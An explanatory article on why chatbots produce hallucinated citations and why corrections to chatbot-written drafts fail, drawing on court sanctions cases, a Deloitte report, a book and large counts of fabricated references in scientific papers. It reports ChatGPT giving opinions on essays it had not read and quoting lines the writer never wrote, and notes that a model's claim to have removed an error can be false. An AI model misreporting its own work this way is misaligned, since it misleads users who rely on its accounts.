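# Hallucinated citations and failed corrections in chatbot-written articles

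## How a chatbot drafts and revises an article

A chatbot is a program that answers written messages using a large language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of writing. Journalists, lawyers, researchers and students use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to draft articles, then ask for changes in the same conversation until they are satisfied. The draft may contain a hallucinated citation, which is a reference that matches no existing work or mixes details of several works. It may also state other false things in the same confident tone. When the user points out an error, the correction can also fail. The model may leave the error in place, remove it but bring it back a few messages later, or worsen a sentence that the user hadn't complained about.

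An ordinary chat has a growing transcript but no list of agreed changes, and often no separate manuscript. These failures look odd to anyone who pictures the chatbot working from both, as a human assistant might.

### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually among the most probable, and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 2,000-word article takes about 2,700 of these steps, at the usual rate of about four tokens for every three words. The model writes references the same way it writes sentences, so it can produce a correctly formatted reference to a work that doesn't exist.

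Only text carries over from one message to the next. A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. OpenAI's developer guide describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so software creates a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle, in which the input for each turn contains all the previous history plus the current message, and the reply becomes part of the next turn's input. Companies offer developers shortcuts, such as passing a pointer to the previous response instead of the whole transcript, but OpenAI still bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

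The transcript is the only record of what the user and model have agreed on. If a user establishes in the fourth message that a reference is false, the reference and the objection both remain in the input. Nothing marks the matter as settled, so the model has to resolve the conflict again in each new reply. Many recent models also write out reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's software keeps that reasoning in the context by default for its newer models, but for older ones it removes the reasoning from earlier turns. If an older model worked out why a source was false, only the explanation in its visible reply carried over to the next turn.

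### What the model has to go on

The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Companies measure it in tokens. Anthropic compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the training data, and says it includes the user's messages, uploaded documents, the model's earlier replies and the reply in progress. On paid Claude plans the newest models have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. In mid-2026 OpenAI's limits for GPT-5.5 Instant were much lower, at 16,000 tokens for free users, 32,000 for Plus subscribers and 128,000 for Pro subscribers.

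A 16,000-token context window holds forty pages of text, by Anthropic's conversion rate. But every full version of the draft stays in the transcript, so six versions of a 2,000-word article fill the window, even without counting the user's messages.

A system prompt is text that the company or a developer places before the conversation, and it goes to the model with every request. *Keeping track of information*, a page from a University of Cambridge programming course, includes a system prompt with instructions to act as a philosophical assistant and answer concisely. System prompts take up space in the context window, like everything else in it.

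Saved memory carries selected details from one chat into another. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the feature does not keep every detail of every conversation, so a correction made in last week's chat may not carry over to today's. Conversely, a memory that ChatGPT saved from a chat may remain after the chat is deleted.

When a conversation approaches the limit, the software has to shorten it. It can drop the oldest turns, but OpenAI tells developers that this can make a system appear to "forget" promises or preferences midway through a long session. It can also replace the older turns with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes this method. Once the input passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens, the model writes a summary, and on later requests the software drops every message that came before it. The default instruction is to include anything helpful, "including the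 state, next steps, learnings etc.", and doesn't specifically mention corrections or rejected sources, although a developer can write a different one. The Claude app stores the full chat history, and the model can still refer to it. OpenAI's equivalent for developers is an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, so nobody can read it to check whether it includes a correction.

Context loss occurs when earlier text leaves the context window or remains there only as a summary. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Editing as Language* that the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex summarise the history once it exceeds a fixed size, regardless of which information the task still needs.

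Text that remains in the window does not all count equally. Attention is the part of the calculation that weighs the earlier tokens, again for each new token. In the standard design, the model gives every earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In a made-up example, a correction is ten tokens long, and each of its tokens scores 5 while every other token scores 0. The correction receives about 60% of the total weight in a conversation of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1.5% in a conversation of 100,000. Real models run many such calculations side by side and in layers, and training can teach them to score an important passage much higher, so longer conversations tend to dilute a correction but don't always do so. The formula also can't delete anything, so a rejected reference keeps some weight for as long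 as it stays in the context window.

### Rewriting everything or changing one passage

A model can revise a document by producing all of it again, which is called a full rewrite. It can also make a targeted edit, in which it changes only a marked passage and software leaves the rest untouched.

Current chatbots can revise a selected passage or a whole draft. In ChatGPT, a draft may appear in an editable area that OpenAI calls a writing block. According to OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, users can select a passage and choose "Ask for changes", or leave the text unselected to revise the whole draft. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* describes a similar command for documents in Claude. The user highlights some text and clicks "Edit with Claude", and the model edits the document there.

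OpenAI's *Introducing canvas* (2024) explains that the company trained its model for canvas, an earlier editing window in ChatGPT, to make targeted edits when users explicitly selected text and otherwise to favour rewrites. This default mattered because many users type their request without selecting any text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record that writing blocks replaced canvas in the GPT-5.5 models on 28 May 2026.

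A full rewrite can introduce errors into any sentence, even one that nobody wanted to change, because the model writes the whole article again token by token, with the old version in its context as a guide. Models copy very accurately, but even a small error rate adds up over thousands of tokens. For illustration, if a model copied each token correctly with an assumed probability of 99.99%, and errors were independent, a 2,700-token article would have about a 76% chance of going through one rewrite without a copying error and about a 7% chance of going through ten. Many errors would be harmless, such as a changed comma or a synonym, but a few would change a date or a surname.

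Targeted edits avoid that risk, but they can miss other passages that depend on the changed text. In their paper on *LEDGER*, a Microsoft system for editing long documents, Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit references such as "Figure 2", implicit ones such as "this result", and looser links between passages on related topics. If a figure's caption is changed, a paragraph ten pages later may describe something the caption no longer mentions. Even changing "Microsoft" to "MS" requires finding every variant of the name in the document.

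A system can give the model the whole document and let it change only the marked part. But Wang and colleagues argue that including the full text costs more and can distract the model from the passages that matter by "diluting attention".

### A false reference over three turns

A short example shows where things can go wrong. A user asks for a paragraph about noise in hospitals and receives this one, in which every name and figure is fictitious:

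> Noise at night disturbs hospital patients. Adler and Moreno (2016) recorded a median of 52 decibels in 14 wards. Halvorsen (2019) found that earplugs gave patients 40 more minutes of sleep. A gain of that size could shorten a hospital stay.

Within the example, let the study by Adler and Moreno be real and the figures from it correct. Halvorsen's study does not exist.

In the second turn, the user points this out and asks the model to remove the reference. A good reply deletes the sentence about Halvorsen and the last sentence, which depends on it. A worse reply deletes the name and year but keeps the 40 minutes without a source, or cites another earplug study that may also be fictitious. If the model rewrites the whole paragraph, it also rewrites the sentence about Adler and Moreno and may change "14 wards" to "40 wards". If the user instead marks the Halvorsen sentence for a targeted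 edit, the Adler and Moreno sentence stays the same, but the paragraph may still end with "a gain of that size" after the edit has removed the gain.

Even if the reply is good, the transcript contains Halvorsen's name at least twice, in the original paragraph and in the user's objection. It appears a third time if the model repeats it in an apology.

In the third turn, the user asks for a shorter version and does not mention Halvorsen. The model has both paragraphs in its context, and the faulty one is more detailed. A condensed version might well keep its finding about sleep, so the study can return one turn after the model removed it. Shortening can also distort the accurate reference. "A median of 52 decibels in 14 wards" may become "an average of over 50 decibels in hospitals", which is a little vaguer and no longer what Adler and Moreno found.

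If the conversation had been long enough for a summary to replace the first two turns, the outcome would have depended on the summary's wording. The summary might have listed both studies as sources. It might also have left out the whole episode, and then the model would have approached a later request for a finding about earplugs with the same tendencies that led it to invent Halvorsen.

The false sentence can also return without any mistake by the model. Many people copy a draft into a word processor and correct it there, but the chat still holds the old paragraph, and the model works from it at the next request. Writing blocks reduce this problem, but only for edits the user makes inside the block, which ChatGPT saves with the conversation and can use in later replies.

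### Four forms of failed correction

A correction fails when the model does not make the requested change, makes it but later undoes it, introduces a new error in its place, or damages other text while making it. Each kind of failure requires a different check.

| Form | In the example | What the user has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not make the change | Halvorsen, or the 40 minutes of sleep, remains after the second turn | The passage in question, straight away |
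| The model makes the change and later undoes it | Halvorsen is absent after the second turn and back in the shortened version | The same passage, after every later revision |
| A new error replaces the old one | Another fictitious study of earplugs takes Halvorsen's place | Every reference that the previous version lacked |
| The change damages other text | 14 wards become 40, or the last sentence refers to a missing gain | The whole text, against the previous version |

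One reply can contain several forms of failed correction. Searching for Halvorsen's name right after the second turn would catch only the most obvious form. The model's covering note is weak evidence that the reference is gone, because the model generates "I have removed the reference" token by token, just as it does the article, and the sentence can be false.

### Three things that users call forgetting

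People who meet these failures often complain that the chatbot has forgotten what they told it. The word covers three situations with different causes.

In one of them, the text is no longer in the context because the software has dropped the correction or a summary has left it out, so the model can follow it only by chance. The likelihood of this depends on the product and the length of the chat. A window of a million tokens holds about 370 versions of a 2,000-word article, so context loss is an unlikely cause for a short piece unless the user has also uploaded many sources or the software summarises early. With a window of 16,000 tokens, it is a likely cause by about the sixth draft. A source document may also never have been fully in the context. Claude's "projects", which are folders of material for a piece of work, load only the content that seems relevant.

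A correction can also be present but have little influence, because it is one line among tens of thousands of tokens and the model calculates the next word mostly from other passages. Even when the correction has more influence, the model may not follow it. A later request may conflict with it, as when a user who has banned a reference asks for a more persuasive text, or habits from training may override it. An instruction such as "do not cite Halvorsen" also supplies the name, so the model may repeat the name because it attended to the instruction.

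A user can roughly test whether the correction is missing from the context window by asking the model to repeat it. If the model can, the correction may have low attention weight, or something else may be overriding it. Users can't easily tell which, because chat products don't display attention weights. Repeating the correction next to the new request should help if its weight was low, but less if something else overrides it. Either problem can contribute to instruction drift, in which a model follows a standing instruction less closely as a conversation goes on, even though the instruction is still in the context window. A larger window helps only when the text is missing, and Anthropic cautions that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows.

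## Published cases in which a corrected text still contained errors

In most published cases of failed correction, someone used an AI tool on a document, a reader complained about errors, and the people responsible issued a corrected version that was still wrong. Some of these cases include dated versions or sworn statements, so readers can trace a false reference from one draft to the next. But people seem to have made most of the corrections, so the cases are weaker evidence about chatbots than their headlines suggest.

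### Three court filings

The fullest record comes from *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the federal court for the Central District of California. The court document (C.D. Cal. 2025) contains the sanctions order, two versions of the faulty brief and sworn declarations from three lawyers. The plaintiff wanted internal documents that the insurer was withholding as privileged. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle such disputes, asked both sides for a short brief.

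The plaintiff's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, submitted a ten-page brief on 14 April 2025. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way. Wilner found some of the cited decisions persuasive and looked them up. A long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products* did not appear in that opinion, and another case, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Wilner emailed the lawyers at about 4 pm. A second version of the brief, with supposedly cosmetic changes, arrived at about the same time, and a third followed two hours later.

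| Version | *National Steel Products* | *Booth v. Allstate* | Other faulty citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, about noon | Invented quotation | Cited, though the case appears not to exist | Present |
| 2, about 4 pm | Same quotation, with stray typing in it | Unchanged | Present |
| 3, about 6 pm | Real words from the opinion, with the wrong page number | Replaced by an Arizona ruling | About half a dozen remain |

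The third version only partly addressed Wilner's two complaints. The wording from *National Steel Products* was now genuine, but it came from a different page. The sentence about how California courts treat claims of privilege, which had relied on *Booth*, now cited a decision of the Arizona Supreme Court.

The lawyers found the other errors only after Wilner ordered them to explain themselves and to check every citation in the original brief. One was another case that appears not to exist, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*. Others were quotations that do not appear in the real decisions cited for them, and smaller errors such as wrong page numbers.

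The lawyers replaced only two citations. A K&L Gates partner declared that the problem had seemed "most likely limited to the issues identified by the Court", and that trouble with the filing system had probably caused it. The associate who drafted the brief had confirmed the two replacements but checked the other citations only after Wilner's order.

Some arithmetic shows why that was a bad bet. Take a brief with nine faulty citations among 27, and a reader who looks up five of them at random. The chance of hitting at least one faulty citation is

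$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{27}{5}} \approx 0.89$$

where the numerator counts the ways to pick five sound citations and the denominator counts the ways to pick any five. To find all nine, the same reader would have to look up about 25 of the 27 on average. So a reader can easily discover that a document has a problem, but needs to check nearly everything to discover how large the problem is. Wilner had looked up only several decisions. Two bad ones among them should have worried the lawyers about all the others.

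A partner at Ellis George used Google's Gemini and two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, to help compile an outline for this brief, and emailed it to the K&L Gates lawyers without mentioning AI. They copied citations from it into their draft. According to the declarations in the C.D. Cal. record, people handled the later correction, with the Ellis George partner sending the replacements and the associate confirming them. Nobody looked further, so errors remained in the brief.

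In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text and filed a corrected brief. The judge found that the corrected brief removed quotation marks from around false statements of law but kept the statements (Will, 2026).

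In an example Will gives, the corrected brief still cited a real 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the principle that people who run companies almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. The decision concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle.

This correction arguably made the brief harder to check. When words are in quotation marks, a reader can search the opinion for them and find out in seconds if they aren't there. Without the marks, the same sentence looks like a lawyer's paraphrase, and the reader has to go through the whole opinion to be sure that it doesn't support the claim. When the defendants complained again, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". *Perconti* is a real case, but it does not support the argument it was cited for.

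Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product. He used it to help draft and condense arguments, and left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In November the court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

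The description of *Perconti* could have been accurate in an earlier draft and become false when the tool condensed it, or it could equally have been false from the start. Checking the earlier drafts is the only way to tell. The failed correction is easier to attribute, because Will blames the lawyer for deleting the quotation marks and keeping the rest.

The third group of lawyers had more warnings than the other two. They worked for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, in a case against Nevada brothels. Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes Judge Andrew Gordon's order at length. The plaintiff's motion cited sources that didn't exist, included false quotations, and cited real cases that did not support the point. One of the defendants, Bistro, listed these AI hallucinations in its opposition.

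The plaintiff's lawyers did not at first withdraw or correct the motion. They replied to Bistro that the complaints were quibbling, and their reply contained misquotations, which Bistro also reported. About a month later the lawyers filed corrections, including an amended motion that "still contained AI hallucinations".

According to Techdirt's headline, the corrected brief "had more fake cases". Gordon's wording fits fake cases left over from the original brief at least as well as newly invented ones, and according to the article's own text, the lawyers continued to rely on a hallucinated citation. A leftover means that somebody failed to remove an error, while a new invention would suggest that somebody went back to an AI tool, or used more of its unchecked output, while making the correction.

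A local lawyer hired for the case had used the AI and accepted responsibility for it. The six NCOSE lawyers were supposed to double-check the citations. They admitted receiving a request to review the draft reply, which mentioned that Bistro was challenging citations. But one of them told the court that they had not read Bistro's opposition, which set out the errors. The same lawyer admitted drafting the amended filings, so a person let the remaining errors through even though a list of faults was already on file.

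### A government report and a book

Deloitte's Australian firm replaced its false references on a larger scale. In July 2025 the Australian government published the firm's 237-page report on a system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found a reference to a book he had never heard of, attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, but outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as concluding that the book was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". The report also cited other works that don't exist and included a false quotation from a federal court judgment.

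The government put a revised version online that October. NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report* says it left out more than a dozen fictitious references and footnotes. Rudge said that in places where the original had a single fake reference, the revised report had "five, six, even seven or eight new ones". He took this to mean that the claims in the text had never been based on any particular source.

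His inference is reasonable, though the number of references doesn't prove it, since a general statement can have eight good sources. The order of events is stronger evidence, because the sentences came before their support. Deloitte maintained that the changes did not affect the report's substance, including its findings and recommendations. If a finding can lose its references without changing, either the references were there only for appearance or the finding rested on something else, such as Deloitte's own examination of the system. The same thing happened on a small scale in *Lacey*, where a nonexistent California case was removed from the *Booth* sentence and an Arizona case was added.

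New references that were real but irrelevant would be worse than invented ones, because a reader who looks up a real title finds it and may stop there. This is only a suspicion for now, since neither NDTV nor Paoli reports whether the new works exist, whether they support the sentences they follow, or who chose them. The revised report disclosed the use of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte said that the tool had helped only with early drafts and that human experts had reviewed the result, and it did not blame the tool for the errors. A consultant might have found the new sources by searching a library catalogue or by asking a chatbot, and the published references could look the same either way.

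Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, on how AI affects what people believe, is a less clear example than the other four cases, in which somebody had complained before the correction. Its errors survived ordinary editing, or entered during it, and became public only after publication.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes errors that remained in his book after five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. In May 2026, five days after the book came out, a *New York Times* reporter asked him for the source of one quotation, from an anonymous researcher at the American defence research agency DARPA. In the end, 26 quotations failed verification.

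Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. To explain the errors, he says the early hallucinations were easy to spot, with dead links and false document identifiers, but some that "read cleanly" got past him and his editors. He also says AI "fixed" some of the quotations during editing.

If the second explanation is right, this is the only one of the five cases in which a model is said to have damaged good text during a revision. The explanation is plausible because a model doing a full rewrite may reword quotations along with everything else. Copy editors know to leave quotations alone, but a request to "refine language" doesn't include that rule unless the user adds it.

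However, this evidence is weak because it is an author's recollection, published after a public embarrassment, and he has an interest in how the blame is divided, even though he writes that the errors were his responsibility. His example is also inconclusive. The book attributed a remark to the journalist Kara Swisher that she never made, and the new edition quotes her correctly. The false version could be a polished form of something she did say, or an invention already present in the first draft.

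The tracked changes might help test Rosenbaum's explanation. If AI "fixed" a quotation that was originally correct, an earlier draft should contain the correct version, and the change should have a date. No draft would contain a correct version of an invented quotation. Comparing the 26 quotations with the manuscript's history would be tedious, but it would let other people check the explanation.

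### Corrections inside a chat

When a chatbot revises its text after a user's correction, a published transcript can show directly that a remaining error was in the model's reply. A court brief is weaker evidence of this because a colleague or filing system could have introduced the error after the correction. However, published conversations usually concern less important documents.

The best-known example is probably *Diabolus Ex Machina* (Guinzburg, 2025), a conversation with ChatGPT published as unedited screenshots. Amanda Guinzburg, a writer, had asked ChatGPT to help her choose several of her essays to link to in a letter to a literary agent. According to a blogger who reposted the opening, ChatGPT quoted lines that she hadn't written, and she began to wonder whether it was reading the essays at all, until it became obvious that it wasn't. The blogger compares its replies to those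 of an insincere, apologetic "serial cheater".

A model can repeat an error after being corrected, without having forgotten anything, because the source was never in its context window. If the software fails to open a link to an essay, the model has only the address, the request for an opinion, and perhaps a title. It can still produce a fluent opinion. The user's objection doesn't supply the missing essay, so a second attempt has no better basis than the first, even if it comes with an apology. Pasting in the full text would probably produce a different result.

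In *Assistant ignores latest instructions and overrides user constraints in edits*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a user complains that when editing, the assistant reverts to earlier interpretations of a task and "repeats previously corrected mistakes", even after clear corrections. The user calls the result "repeated correction loops". This resembles the invented Halvorsen example, where a study disappears in one turn and returns in the next.

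The post includes no transcript and doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell whether the instructions were as explicit as the user believed. The user blames a fault in how the system tracks the state of the conversation. This may be loosely right, but context loss, a correction given too little weight, or a conflicting request could each produce the same behaviour.

The user asks in the post for the latest instruction to override all earlier context, but this remedy also has a flaw. A user who banned a false study and then asked for a shorter version would cancel the ban. People want some old instructions to stay in force and others to lapse, and they seldom say which.

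### A person's mistake or a model's

Even the people involved can't always tell where an error came from. The Ellis George partner who wrote the outline in *Lacey* had made notes from three tools, and by the time anyone asked, the errors existed only in that outline. He swore that it was unclear whether he had copied his research wrongly or one of the tools had returned false information.

The declarations in the C.D. Cal. record also contain errors that look very much like a chatbot's. Both K&L Gates lawyers state that Wilner's email had questioned the "Boone" decision, but it had questioned *Booth*. *Boone v. Vanliner* is a different case, which the lawyers cite later in the same declarations as better support for the same point. All three declarations also give page 477 for the wording from *National Steel Products*, but Wilner had found the genuine wording on page 483. One of the K&L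 Gates lawyers swore to never having used AI for legal research or motions, and the other swore that the firm had not used it on the brief. The confusion of *Booth* with *Boone* is therefore presumably human, and one lawyer may have copied it from the other.

A person who opens the wrong draft can also restore an error that a colleague already removed. Before the second version of the *Lacey* brief went out, a legal assistant noticed that the team was working from several drafts at once. The Ellis George partner suspected that the disputed quotation had changed between versions because someone had uploaded a different draft. The finished document won't show whether a person or a chatbot restored the error.

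A record of how the text was produced would settle the question. Will asked for roughly this in *Leiske*. In July she ordered a timeline showing how and when the lawyer had used the AI tool, who had entered the prompts and how the output had got into the brief. She also asked why he had removed the quotation marks and kept the false propositions, and whether he had read the underlying opinions at the time. With the prompts, the replies and every saved draft, an investigator could usually find the first version that contained an error and see who or what had written it.

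Few writers keep such a record. If a user corrects the draft in a word processor, the chat log may show the model repeating the old error but not the user's correction.

### How often, and from what cause

The five cases show that a corrected document can go out with serious errors still in it, even when lawyers or professional editors have worked on it. False citations are often plausible, and experts have little reason to look up a claim that agrees with what they already believe. Wilner remarked that the invented material in *Lacey* wasn't far off about the law, and the lawyers easily found other decisions for the proposition they had attributed to *Booth*.

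In every case, the first person to point out the errors was an outsider: a special master, opposing lawyers in two cases, an academic who knew the supposed author's field, and a newspaper reporter. Court filings are likely to be overrepresented among known cases, because an opponent has a reason to look for faults and a judge may publish the result. An article on a company's website has no opponent or judge, so the same errors there may never be noticed.

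Successful corrections are also missing from the record. If the *Lacey* lawyers had checked all 27 citations on the afternoon of Wilner's email and disclosed that they had used AI, there might have been no sanctions order. Nobody knows how many documents were fully corrected in the same period, so these cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They also can't show whether newer models do better. Deloitte's report, for example, involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

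The cause of an error is still harder to establish. Even if Rosenbaum could show that one of his 26 quotations was correct in an early draft and that a chatbot made it false in a later one, the reason could have been a copying error in a full rewrite, context loss or a conflicting request. The visible chat might not be enough to identify which, because it doesn't show what the software sent to the model. Finding out takes repeated trials on the same document, with one condition changed at a time.

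## Fabricated references: how common they are and why models produce them

Counts that cover millions of references show how often false references reach readers and whether the problem is growing, but they can't show who introduced a particular error. Every count depends heavily on the rule used to decide that a cited work doesn't exist. Two teams that examined the same archive of biomedical papers found rates that differed by a factor of at least twenty.

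### Counts in scientific papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues published the best-known count in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. The figure was one in 458 for 2025 and one in 2,828 for 2023.

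*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes how Topaz's team looked for fabricated references. The team collected 125.6 million references from about 2.5 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They checked the 97.1 million that had a DOI or a PubMed ID, codes that each identify one publication. Software looked up each code and compared the record with the reference. The team counted a reference as fabricated if the two disagreed and the title appeared in none of four large databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, about 1.4 per affected paper, though Topaz told HealthDay of one paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake.

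Retraction Watch puts the rise at twelvefold, which is steeper than the figures for papers suggest. It fits HealthDay's figures for fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which were about four in 2023 and 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total number of hallucinated references without classifying any single reference as fabricated. They looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, from which they drew a random tenth of recent papers. Some titles fail to match even when the reference is real, because the databases lack the work or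 the software misreads the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the failure rate from before chatbots as background and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

The failure rate was fairly steady until late 2022 and climbed fastest from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. That came to about 12,700 references in one month. The widely quoted total for 2025, 146,932, is partly a projection, based on the trend continuing until December.

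Most of the affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share in which at least half failed rose by only 0.1. An editor who looks only for reference lists that are fabricated throughout will therefore miss most cases. The researchers who wrote these papers also tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, and small teams had higher rates of bad references than large ones, perhaps because fewer people read the list before it went out.

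Existing checks stop few of these references. Hallucinated references were far more common in submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected than in those they accepted, reaching 2.2% in the rejected group by August 2025. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references got past moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions after peer review and copy-editing.

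Two smaller studies checked the suspicious references by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software picked out references that mentioned arXiv or a conference in the same family, and flagged a title if no database entry matched at least 90% of it, letter by letter. The researchers then searched for the flagged works themselves. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, 154 of them at EMNLP 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

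In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers, all from 2025 and early 2026. The SIGCSE Technical Symposium had the most, with three in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The number of symposium papers containing them rose less sharply, from three to seven, or 2.3% of the 2026 proceedings. One careless author can substantially change reference counts this small, and a single paper at another conference contained seven hallucinated references.

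### What false matches do to the figures

Fabricated references are a tiny share of all references, so software that looks for them mostly finds something else. Take a made-up batch of 100,000 references, of which 100 are fabricated. Suppose the software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones, which is 999 references. Then the share of flagged references that are really fabricated is

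$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 0.083$$

and somebody has to find and discard the other 92% by hand.

The hand-checked studies discarded a similar share of what the software flagged. Sakai and colleagues started with 2,950 papers containing at least one flagged reference and confirmed a hallucination in 295 of them. Denny and colleagues cut 464 candidates to 30. Many false alarms came from errors in the records the software used for comparison. In one publisher's file, the author "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar", although the printed paper had the name right. Ready-made tools also raise false alarms. Badalova and Mayr ran five of them on a set that included 71 real references, and each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of these.

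A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain a hallucinated one than a paper with a single flag. In the conference data, 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained a confirmed hallucination, compared with 61% of papers with four and all papers with nine or more. Misread titles tend to be isolated accidents, while an author who accepted one reference from a chatbot has often accepted others.

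Checking flagged references by hand gives a much lower share of affected conference papers, but much faster growth. The share of papers with a flagged reference rose from 14.3% in 2024 to 18.1% in 2025, while the share confirmed by hand rose about ninefold, from 0.28% to 2.59%. A steady rate of false alarms had hidden most of the increase.

These conference figures also allow a rough test of the method that Zhao and colleagues used, which subtracts the background instead of checking it. Subtraction would give a rise of 3.8 percentage points, while hand checking gave 2.3, about 60% as much. Some of the difference may be real fabrications that the cautious human checkers let pass, so subtraction seems to overestimate the rise somewhat, but not wildly.

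Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers, or roughly 0.01% of all references, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for nearly the same period. The gap is probably partly due to Topaz's team leaving out references without an identifying code, which made up nearly a quarter of the total. Publishers often add these codes by looking up the cited work, which fails if the work doesn't exist, so the excluded references could contain more than their share of fabrications. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues may also be too high because it may include real works that were too new for the databases. This is more likely for papers from 2025, which cite many works from that year, than for papers from 2021, whose references have had years to be indexed.

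Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that AI is behind the rise. They estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts, and subfields with more AI use had more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. The relationship also held for individual papers. This evidence doesn't fully rule out the indexing explanation, because computer scientists both use chatbots heavily and cite very recent work. But the number of titles that people have searched for and failed to find also increased, and a delay in indexing can't explain those.

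Topaz's figure may itself need adjustment. Practical Neurology notes that the team's validation estimated precision (the share of flagged references that are truly fabricated) but not recall (the share of all fabricated references that the method catches). According to the news site The Slop, three reviewers checked 500 flagged references and agreed in about seven cases out of ten, though no other source confirms this figure. If that rate applied to the published total, about 2,800 of the 4,046 references would be fabricated. An unknown number of fabricated references that the method missed would then need to be added.

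The two largest counts also leave out a common kind of hallucinated citation, one that gives a real title with false details. The *Lancet* letter, as quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* (2026), defines fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". Only 13 of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed fit that definition. The other 17 had real titles, but each listed at least one invented author.

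| Count | Invented title | Real title with false authors | Real work missing from databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Counted, if the reference has a code | Left out | May be counted by mistake |
| Zhao and colleagues | Included in the estimate | Left out | Subtracted as background |
| Sakai and colleagues | Counted after a hand check | Mostly missed, because the title matches | Removed by hand |
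| Denny and colleagues | Counted after a hand check, for citations to the field's own venues | Counted after a hand check | Removed by hand |

A confirmed hallucinated reference doesn't prove that the author used a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on tricking language models, and at least two published papers cited it. Anyone who copied that entry would have a false reference without using an AI tool. Topaz's team also left the cause open, listing careless use of AI, paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and deliberate misconduct as possible causes.

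### Counts in court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, maintains the most widely cited list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The list had grown to 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

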